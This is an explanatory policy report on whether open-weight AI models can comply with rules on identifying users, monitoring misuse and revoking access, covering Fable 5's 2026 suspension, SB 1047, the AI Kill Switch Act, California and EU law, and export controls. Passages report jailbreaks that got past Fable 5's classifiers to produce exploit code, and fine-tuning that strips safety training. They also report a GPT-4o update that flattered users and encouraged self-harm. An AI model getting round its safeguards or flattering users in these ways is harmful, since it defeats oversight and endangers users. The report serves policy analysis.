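# Can open-weight AI models meet rules on user identification, monitoring and revocable access without central control?

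## How hosted models identify, monitor and cut off users, and what changes after a download

An open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with a little code they are enough to run it. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it through an account or a programming interface (API).

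Some laws, bills and proposals call for whoever offers a powerful model to identify its users, monitor for misuse and be able to cut off access. A hosted service can do all of this on its servers, but after a download the developer has no server between the user and the model. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether open-weight models can meet these expectations, whether they should, and who would hold the controls if they did.

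### What a developer releases

Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. People who have the finished weights avoid that expense. They can run the model to produce output (inference) or train it a little further to change its behaviour (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, but it can also stop it from refusing harmful requests. The result is a derivative model, which its maker can publish in turn.

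Many people call all open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and with permission to use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Meta publishes the weights and inference code of its Llama models, but it withholds the training code and releases the models under a restrictive licence, so Bengio and colleagues class Llama only as open-weight. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source. This dispute matters little for controlling users, because the weights alone are enough to run a model where its developer cannot see how it is used. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it cannot technically prevent them.

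Several arrangements between complete secrecy and complete openness let people use a model while the provider keeps the weights. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic lets outside software send requests to Claude. OpenAI has also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, but only on OpenAI's machines, where the company can inspect the training data and stop the job.

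### One request through a hosted service

When a programmer asks a hosted model to look for security flaws in a piece of code, the request travels over the internet with a credential attached. The service identifies the user by checking that credential against an account. The provider chooses how much proof of identity an account requires, which may be an email address and a payment card, or a passport. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which come from banking, require a business to verify who a customer is before serving them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that the same practice helps AI developers monitor usage and grant access selectively.

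Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how monitoring works for Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, examine each exchange as it happens. If they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, they block Fable 5 from responding, and the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it concedes that users will sometimes get past them with unusual prompts, a practice called jailbreaking.

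Classifiers judge each exchange as it happens, and logs add a slower kind of monitoring. With logs, staff could notice that one account had tried forty variants of the same forbidden request over several days. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic defends this policy as necessary for studying jailbreaks but admits that the policy has a real downside with customers.

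Inference runs on machines the provider controls, and the user receives only the output. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and so has no working model to keep when access ends. The provider can cut off one user by disabling an account, or everyone by taking the model off its servers. It can also repair a model already in use. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's release of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company had no way to reverse.

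Hosting does not fully protect a model. A rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anyone who stole the weights would have everything a download provides, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

The developer does not always host the model alone. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through three cloud services, Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Requests then pass through a second company with its own accounts and servers.

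### The same request to a downloaded copy

If the programmer instead downloads gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, and asks it the same question on an office machine, the request never leaves the building. It goes through no account check, and no classifier screens it unless the programmer installs one. Nobody else receives a log. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be centrally monitored or moderated".

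Some developers publish content filters alongside their weights. Companies building products on the model have good reason to use them, but anyone can leave them out. The refusals that a developer trains into the weights are not much harder to remove. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples and some minutes of fine-tuning can undo even methods designed to resist tampering. In experiments by the institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing dangerous material from the training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. But removing that material limits what the model knows for every user, and does not give anyone a way to identify or stop a particular user.

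Developers also cannot revoke access to a downloaded model, unless processors are built to run only authorised copies. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard such removals as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Determined wrongdoers can look for a copy posted elsewhere, or may already have one on disk. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

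Some users want a downloaded model for these reasons. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a company that used an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion into its systems. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the company could guarantee that none of its sensitive data went elsewhere. A regulator might want somebody to hold a log of such work, but the company chose the model so that no outsider would have one.

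Other users of open-weight models send their requests to a host, a company that runs the model for paying customers, instead of downloading the weights. The host, rather than the developer, then controls the accounts, logs and servers. It can close a customer's account, but it cannot prevent the customer from opening one with another host or downloading the weights.

| How the user reaches the model | Who can identify the user | Who can monitor use | Who can revoke access |
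|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own hosted service | Developer, as far as its account records go | Developer | Developer, for one account or for everyone |
| Closed model through a cloud company | Cloud company, and the developer if their contract allows | Either or both, depending on the contract | Either, on the servers it controls |
| Open-weight model through a host | Host | Host | Host, on its own servers only |
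| Downloaded copy | Nobody, unless the download itself required identification | Only whoever runs the copy | Nobody; a platform can only stop further downloads from its own site |

### Three meanings of centralisation

The table is relevant to a recurring objection that user controls would "centralise" open AI. Centralisation means that users depend on one or a few parties that can observe them or cut them off. These may be the developer, a small group of hosts, or a state, and a policy that reduces users' dependence on one may not reduce their dependence on another.

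A developer controls a hosted model by default. Once the weights are public, the developer has no more power over a stranger's copy than anyone else has.

A few licensed hosts could still control access to a model after its weights are openly released. For example, a law could let anyone publish weights but allow only a handful of approved companies to run the most capable models. The developer would see none of the users' requests, but users would still need an account with an approved company. Hardware costs can have a similar effect without any law, because a user who cannot afford the machines for a very large model has to rent them or use a host.

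A state controls models by giving orders to developers or hosts, so it needs someone within its jurisdiction who can carry them out. Sometimes a request is enough. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said at the time that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Anthropic received an order, rather than a request, in the same month.

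### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had the safeguards described above. Mythos 5 had fewer of them, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directing it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter placed the models under export controls for any location outside the United States and for foreign persons within it.

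Legally, Anthropic now needed a licence from the Commerce Department to provide the models to a foreign person. According to Harvard Law Review, the regulation's definition of a foreign person includes every individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as entities incorporated elsewhere. It is doubtful that access to a hosted model counts as an export, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June disputes that it does.

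To cut off only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship and residence status. An internet address gives a rough location at best, and the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, including some Anthropic employees. Logs and classifiers could not identify these users either, because they record what users ask, not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide and left its other models running.

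Revocation worked on a large scale. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Selective revocation failed because the company could not identify which users to cut off. How much this failure reflects on hosted services in general depends on how much weight one gives to the deadline. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. With some weeks' notice, it could presumably have asked users for proof of nationality, though this would have cost money and reduced their privacy. A hosted service can collect such information later because users must go through their accounts each time they use the model, whereas people who have downloaded a model never have to return to the provider.

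Identification can also be partial, as it was with Mythos 5. Its users worked for partners that Anthropic had picked, but knowing a user's organisation does not establish the user's nationality, and they lost access on 12 June like everyone else. Yet Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. On 26 June the government approved access for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government could approve a list of named organisations, and no such list existed for Fable 5's public users.

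The dispute behind the order concerned monitoring. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's classifiers and led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that less capable models could do the same. Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive refused. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a remedy that only the operator of a server could apply to all users at once. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored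 general access to Fable 5 the next day. The cloud companies' customers had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access on each of those services.

On 13 June, while both models were unavailable, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. According to Lawfare, Z.ai promised borderless access and marketed GLM-5.2 as a model that any enterprise could download and run on its own hardware. A government with authority over Z.ai could order it to take the files down or keep its next model closed, but neither order would stop copies already downloaded from working.

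## What existing and proposed rules require

None of the laws and bills below requires a developer to identify or monitor the people who download its weights. Most of the duties fall on companies that run models or rent out computers, and cover only what those companies control. A California clause on licences and the European Union's power to recall a model also apply to copies held by other people, but neither provides a way to stop those copies from running.

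| Rule and status | Whom it binds | Identifying users | Monitoring use | Cutting off access | Does publishing weights trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Developers of very costly models; operators of large computing clusters | Cluster customers only | Incident reports; access logs at clusters | Yes, for copies the developer controls and for cluster customers | Risk duties yes, shutdown of others' copies no |
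| AI Kill Switch Act (bill introduced July 2026) | Companies earning $500 million or more from offering a costly model as a service | No | Incident reports | Yes | Not by itself |
| California AI Transparency Act (in force, amended September 2026) | Makers of image, video and audio generators; download sites from 2027 | No | No | By ending a licence or removing a download | Yes |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models | No | Incident reports for the most capable models | The Commission can require withdrawal or recall | Yes, with an exemption from some duties |
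| US export controls (in force) | Anyone exporting controlled technology | Nationality and location, in effect | No | Yes, for people who need a licence | No, if anyone may download and share them |

### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to have a shutdown capability before they began training. In its final form it covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as the law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *Regulating the Future* (2024). Legislators had rewritten the definition of a "full shutdown" twice between April and August, and each version would have affected downloaded copies differently.

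The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), called the full shutdown capability a "kill switch". In the California Legislature's April draft, full shutdown meant that a model ceased to operate, "including all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices" in the custody, control or possession "of a person". The draft left open who that person was. If it was the developer, the duty covered only machines the developer owned or rented. But the bill defined a person as any individual or company, and on that reading a developer needed a way to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop, which nobody who had published weights could have done. Because unmodified copies counted as derivative models, a download alone created this problem.

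Developers could avoid the April shutdown duty by showing that a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". They had to rule out, with a safety margin, that the model could help cause mass casualties or comparable harm, even after others had modified it. A model weaker than one already exempt also qualified. The duty would therefore have applied to open models near the frontier but not to much weaker ones.

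By June the definition covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer", although it still listed the covered model without that limit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain an immutable kill switch. The version the California Legislature passed in August applied the same limit to the covered model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the shutdown requirement does not apply to copies of released weights held by other people, because the developer does not control them. A developer that only published weights would still have had to be able to stop its own training run and copies.

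The final bill would still have forbidden a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would have had to test for this risk before release, taking later modifications into account, and take reasonable care over safeguards. These provisions covered derivatives even if the developer did not control them. Because a developer could not recall published weights, it would have had to deal with the risk of misuse before release.

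Responsibility passed to someone else only if that person fine-tuned the model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and, in the final text, more than $10 million of computing. The Assembly committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee safety up to that limit. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens. A modification could therefore remove a safeguard while being far too small to shift legal responsibility.

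The bill's identification rules concerned people who rented computers. The operator of a large cluster had to collect the name, payment details and contact information of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. It also had to record the customer's internet addresses and access times, keep its compliance records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines on which the customer trained or operated models. The smallest cluster within the definition, running at its theoretical maximum, would have needed about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The rule would never have applied to an ordinary user of a downloaded model. It might have applied to a big host that rented such a cluster to run open-weight models, and the cluster's operator could then have stopped those copies by turning off the hardware. A federal proposal would similarly require cloud companies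 to identify foreign customers who rent their computers.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The law applies to models released as weights, but it has no requirements for shutdown or user identification.

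### The AI Kill Switch Act applied to three firms

Shutdown returned as a federal proposal on 23 July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to make rules requiring each "covered entity" to maintain four technical capabilities. The company must be able to:

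- stop the model's inference;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shut the model down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

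A hosted service already has most of these capabilities, and Anthropic used several of them to withdraw Fable 5. The bill does not require a company to identify its users, since it can suspend an account without knowing the holder's name. The bill also sets out no general duty to monitor, although a company would struggle to suspend a "use pattern" without records of use. A covered entity must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

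The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. A company is a covered entity only if it meets three tests: it operates such a system or a product containing one, it offers the system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Anyone who operates a system or makes it available only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the bill as placing a duty on developers. But the tests concern running a model and earning money from it, so the bill can cover a company that trained nothing and leave out one that trained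 a leading model and gave it away.

Three imaginary firms illustrate the boundaries of the rules. Two of them, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model with $300 million worth of computing power and published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use.

Alder only offers its model for download. A download page is probably not a "similar mechanism", because the provider does not keep running the model after a download, as it does with an interface or a hosted service. Even if a court disagreed, Alder would not be covered, because it gives the model away and so fails the revenue test. It therefore does not need the non-commercial exemption, which would not apply anyway because its licence allows businesses to use the model.

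Birch also earns $2 billion a year selling access to its model on its own servers. It meets every test, so it must have all four capabilities on those servers. It is less clear whether its duty extends to downloaded copies, because the bill requires Birch to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity", and a copy on somebody else's computer may not fit that phrase. The final version of SB 1047 included the words "controlled by a developer", but the Kill Switch Act has nothing equivalent. The narrow reading, which excludes downloaded copies, seems more sensible, since Congress would otherwise be ordering Birch to maintain a capability that does not exist. But a Secretary who preferred the wide reading could force Birch to choose between publishing its weights and complying with the law. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million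 a day for defying an emergency order.

Cedar is a small host that has downloaded both models and sells access to them for $20 million a year. It operates the models and offers them through an interface, but its revenue is far below the threshold, so it is not covered unless its affiliates earn enough from the technology to make up the difference. A user whom Birch suspends can open an account with Cedar and keep using the same weights. Fifty hosts of Cedar's size could serve Alder's model, and no company would be required to have a way to shut it down. A large cloud company that earned more than $500 million from the model would be required to have one, even though only Alder had trained it.

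These outcomes could change without a new vote in Congress. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology every year and, in doing so, consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The bill does not specify how this should affect the definitions. The Secretary could treat the fact that nobody can shut down copies of open-weight models as a reason either to exempt the models or to cover their developers.

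The emergency power is narrower than the bill's sponsors imply, because the Secretary may order a shutdown only after a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents are interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control. Anything that happens in structured testing is excluded. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 episode, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", but the prompts that Amazon's researchers used to get past a classifier do not obviously qualify as a covered incident.

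### California's duty to end a licence

The California AI Transparency Act, which came into operation on 2 August 2026, requires providers to put a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The label must give the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The law doesn't cover text, so text-only models such as gpt-oss-120b fall outside it. Someone who runs a downloaded image generator may be able to delete the code that adds the label, which California tries to address through the licence.

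Under the original clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system's labelling capability. If the provider discovers that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Revocation ends only the permission to use the system, so whoever keeps using the copy breaks the law.

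Open licences normally contain no such power. In June 2026, GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting to the clause. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because a company that builds a product on someone else's component needs to know that nobody can withdraw it later. They added that the law already binds developers who modify and deploy a system, so the state could act against them directly. They proposed instead following the EU's transparency code, under which the developer of an open model need only use its documentation to tell later users about good practice.

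In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. He argued that the widely used AI systems are not free software, and that GitHub had not named one whose distribution the law would prevent. Permissive licences such as MIT let distributors add their own terms. Under the GPL, which requires people who share modified versions to pass on the same freedoms, anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and the law must stop distributing the work.

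Kühn is right that the conflict can be avoided in theory, but his solutions would bring about much of what the coalition feared. If a developer adds a termination clause to the MIT licence, recipients lose the assurance that led them to choose MIT. Under the GPL, the conflict ends because the model is no longer distributed. His claim that there are no real examples is also doubtful, since Black Forest Labs itself has published weights for its FLUX.1 schnell image model under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is expressly irrevocable. Kühn might answer that weights without training data are not free software, but a termination clause would still contradict the licence.

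The 2026 amendments, in SB 1000, weakened the duty to act but extended it to more parties. An early version shortened the deadline for revocation to 48 hours, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. By June the deadline was 72 hours, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described two new limits in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). A provider would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, and it would have no duty to monitor or investigate licensees. The 72-hour deadline was still in the bill in August, TechInformed reported in *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

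The Build, a software blog, concluded that the clause would have almost no effect on people who publish weights under permissive licences, because they would have no identifiable licensees and no obligation to look for any. That is true of enforcement, but the draft also required the provider to write a power to revoke, suspend or terminate into the licence. A standard open licence fails that requirement on the day of release, before anyone has removed a label. Because the duty to act covers only identifiable licensees, a developer that requires registration before download may one day have to act against the people who registered, which it could avoid by allowing anonymous downloads.

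Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). That summary does not cover the licence clause, so the details here come from the summer drafts. It does confirm the larger change, which is that the law now applies to any generative system publicly accessible in California, where previously it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned image model for anyone to download may therefore be a provider with the same labelling duties as a large company.

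The June draft also barred providers from making access to their systems depend on personal information beyond what was strictly necessary to comply with the Act. This provision is in tension with know-your-customer rules. Read literally, it would have prevented the maker of an image generator from requiring a passport to guard against misuse, unless another law allowed this.

An earlier amendment, AB 853, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), imposes a separate duty on sites that distribute weights from 1 January 2027. Under the text quoted by The Build, a hosting platform "shall not knowingly make available" a generative system that fails to place the required labels. Hugging Face, for example, would have to remove a model from its site once it knows of a failure. The end of the user threshold extends this duty from the models of a few large companies to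 those of anyone who uploads one. The Build predicts that platforms facing penalties of $5,000 per violation per day will use filters or blanket upload rules instead of assessing each model.

How strictly California can apply these rules to open-weight models depends on two phrases in the August draft. Labels had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that an open-weight model's output can hardly meet when users can edit the software. However, the whole obligation applied only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The Build points out that this clause either excuses open-weight models or leaves them illegal to publish. The first reading is more natural, since legislators who meant to ban open image generators would probably have done so explicitly. Under that reading, developers would still have to release their models with labelling switched on.

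### The EU's exemption and its recall power

The EU's AI Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed the model and placed it on the European market. The Act's preamble mentions direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, so publishing weights there is covered too. An ordinary provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

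Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two of those duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large users to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must request a separate licence. Losing the exemption means more paperwork for Meta, but none of the ordinary duties involves identifying users, monitoring them or cutting off their access.

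Providers also lose the exemption when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, although a provider can contest the presumption. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties do not include know-your-customer checks, except possibly as a way of reducing risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models suggests limiting access to vetted users, or holding back the weights at first, as possible measures. A developer may still publish the weights if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable without controls on users. That could be difficult to show for a model with serious cyber or biological capabilities, in which case the Act would indirectly discourage open release.

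Under Article 93 the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, though not specifically for models, and the difference matters for weights already in circulation. Withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A provider of open weights can attempt this by deleting its own files and asking Hugging Face and other hosts to do the same. Recall aims to get a system back from those who have it, or to disable its use. The provider could publish an appeal to delete the model, but few people would be obliged to comply. Since both definitions depend on what a measure aims to achieve, a provider that made every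 reasonable effort could fairly argue that it had complied, even if thousands of copies were still running. The Commission could reply that the provider created the difficulty by releasing the weights.

### Export controls and published weights

US export regulations come closest to requiring suppliers to identify every user, because suppliers must know which users are foreign. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under these regulations in June 2026. But the regulations do not apply to "published" technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, including material posted on a website open to everyone.

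The Commerce Department applied the same principle to AI models in a January 2025 rule controlling the export of the weights of the most compute-intensive models. The rule did not cover models whose weights had been published. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The general exclusion for published material is much older and does not depend on the 2025 rule.

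As a result, giving a model to everyone can be easier than giving it to some people. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights before 12 June, the regulations on which the Commerce Secretary's letter was based would not have covered them, and foreigners could lawfully have kept using them. The Commerce Department required a licence for the hosted model.

A developer that releases weights only to approved applicants, and forbids them to pass the files on, may lose the exclusion because the weights are no longer available without restriction. If the department's controls cover the model, the developer must establish each applicant's nationality and location before sending the files. A developer that let anyone download and share an equally capable model would not have to identify the people who downloaded it.

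## Four positions on whether open models can or should comply

Existing rules place almost no duties on people who download weights. In July 2026 the release of a Chinese model set off a dispute about whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Some participants want developers to keep the most dangerous models on servers. Others would put duties on hosts and download sites, or build controls into the weights or the chips that run them. A large industry coalition opposes restrictions on open models and would rely on stronger defences instead.

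### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At first it was available only as a hosted service, and within days demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity so much that the company stopped taking new subscriptions. Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On a benchmark of practical tasks from 44 occupations, K3 came third, behind versions of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). The US government had made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 a month earlier. Once Moonshot released K3's weights, anyone with enough hardware would be able to run a model not far behind Fable 5.

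Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, wrote that the Trump administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models, for example by warning of possible backdoors. He later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supported open release until AI became too dangerous. White House adviser David Sacks, who had criticised Anthropic in June, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

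US officials had considered such measures before. In 2025 the Commerce Department weighed adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named companies. The White House weighed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who worried about innovation stopped these plans, and that K3 revived interest in them. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, as Stout recounts in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

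Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter against restricting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

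In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework does not restrict open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the treatment of Chinese models remained unresolved.

### Keeping the most dangerous models on servers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept that nobody can monitor or recall a downloaded copy. They conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most dangerous models at all. The two researchers, who work for the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, would sort models into three tiers:

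- Models for learning would have deliberately limited capabilities, and anyone could download them anonymously.
- Models for research and business would carry controls that increase with capability. Weaker ones might have open weights. For stronger ones, users might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, either through a hosted service or through a gated download, which gives the files only to identified or approved people.
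- Frontier models would stay on servers, whose operators would vet users, keep records of what they do and be able to cut them off.

Regulators, rather than developers, would assign the tiers. They would assess a model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and assign the highest tier it reaches on any of these. A tutoring model that could also give serious help with designing a pathogen would therefore count as a frontier model, whatever its developer's stated purpose.

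Toh and Jain mainly argue that a regulator can test the model a developer plans to publish, but users may then run versions with the safeguards removed. Nobody has to test such a version before using it, and the developer may never learn that it exists. Developers can still infer some misuse from abuse of comparable hosted services, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests.

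Critics reply that closed models are vulnerable too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain answer that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the attacker's access. This works only if the provider notices the attack, but a developer that has published its weights cannot cut off an attacker even then.

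The threshold is harder to defend. Toh and Jain would separate the tiers with tests, such as how much a model helps with biological or cyber attacks, but they set no cutoff scores. They also describe the top tier as models "at or near the frontier", and the frontier keeps moving. In two years K3 will probably be far behind it, but will still be able to give an attacker any help it can give today. A threshold based on danger would therefore keep K3 on servers indefinitely, while one based on the frontier would eventually allow its release.

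Toh and Jain concede that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers in other countries to publish anyway, so they claim only that frontier weights would spread less often and at a higher price.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a milder version. Developers could release a model openly when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. This places a burden of proof on developers that may be impossible to meet. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A capable but harmless model might therefore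 never qualify for open release.

Companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain from any rule that prevents the release of comparable open models. The State of AI, a news site, makes this point about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but two of the three later signed the letter against restrictions.

### Amodei's case for testing every capable model

Amodei's view is narrower than Toh and Jain's. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. But he considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, because their developers lose control of them at release.

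Amodei proposes mandatory tests before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and he welcomes industry proposals to exempt weaker models built by startups and universities. He thinks the tests should determine whether a particular open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce that risk. The tests would have to be global to be effective. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, because that would serve its interests. His other two proposals, stricter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, are aimed mainly at Chinese military power and do not depend on whether anyone publishes weights.

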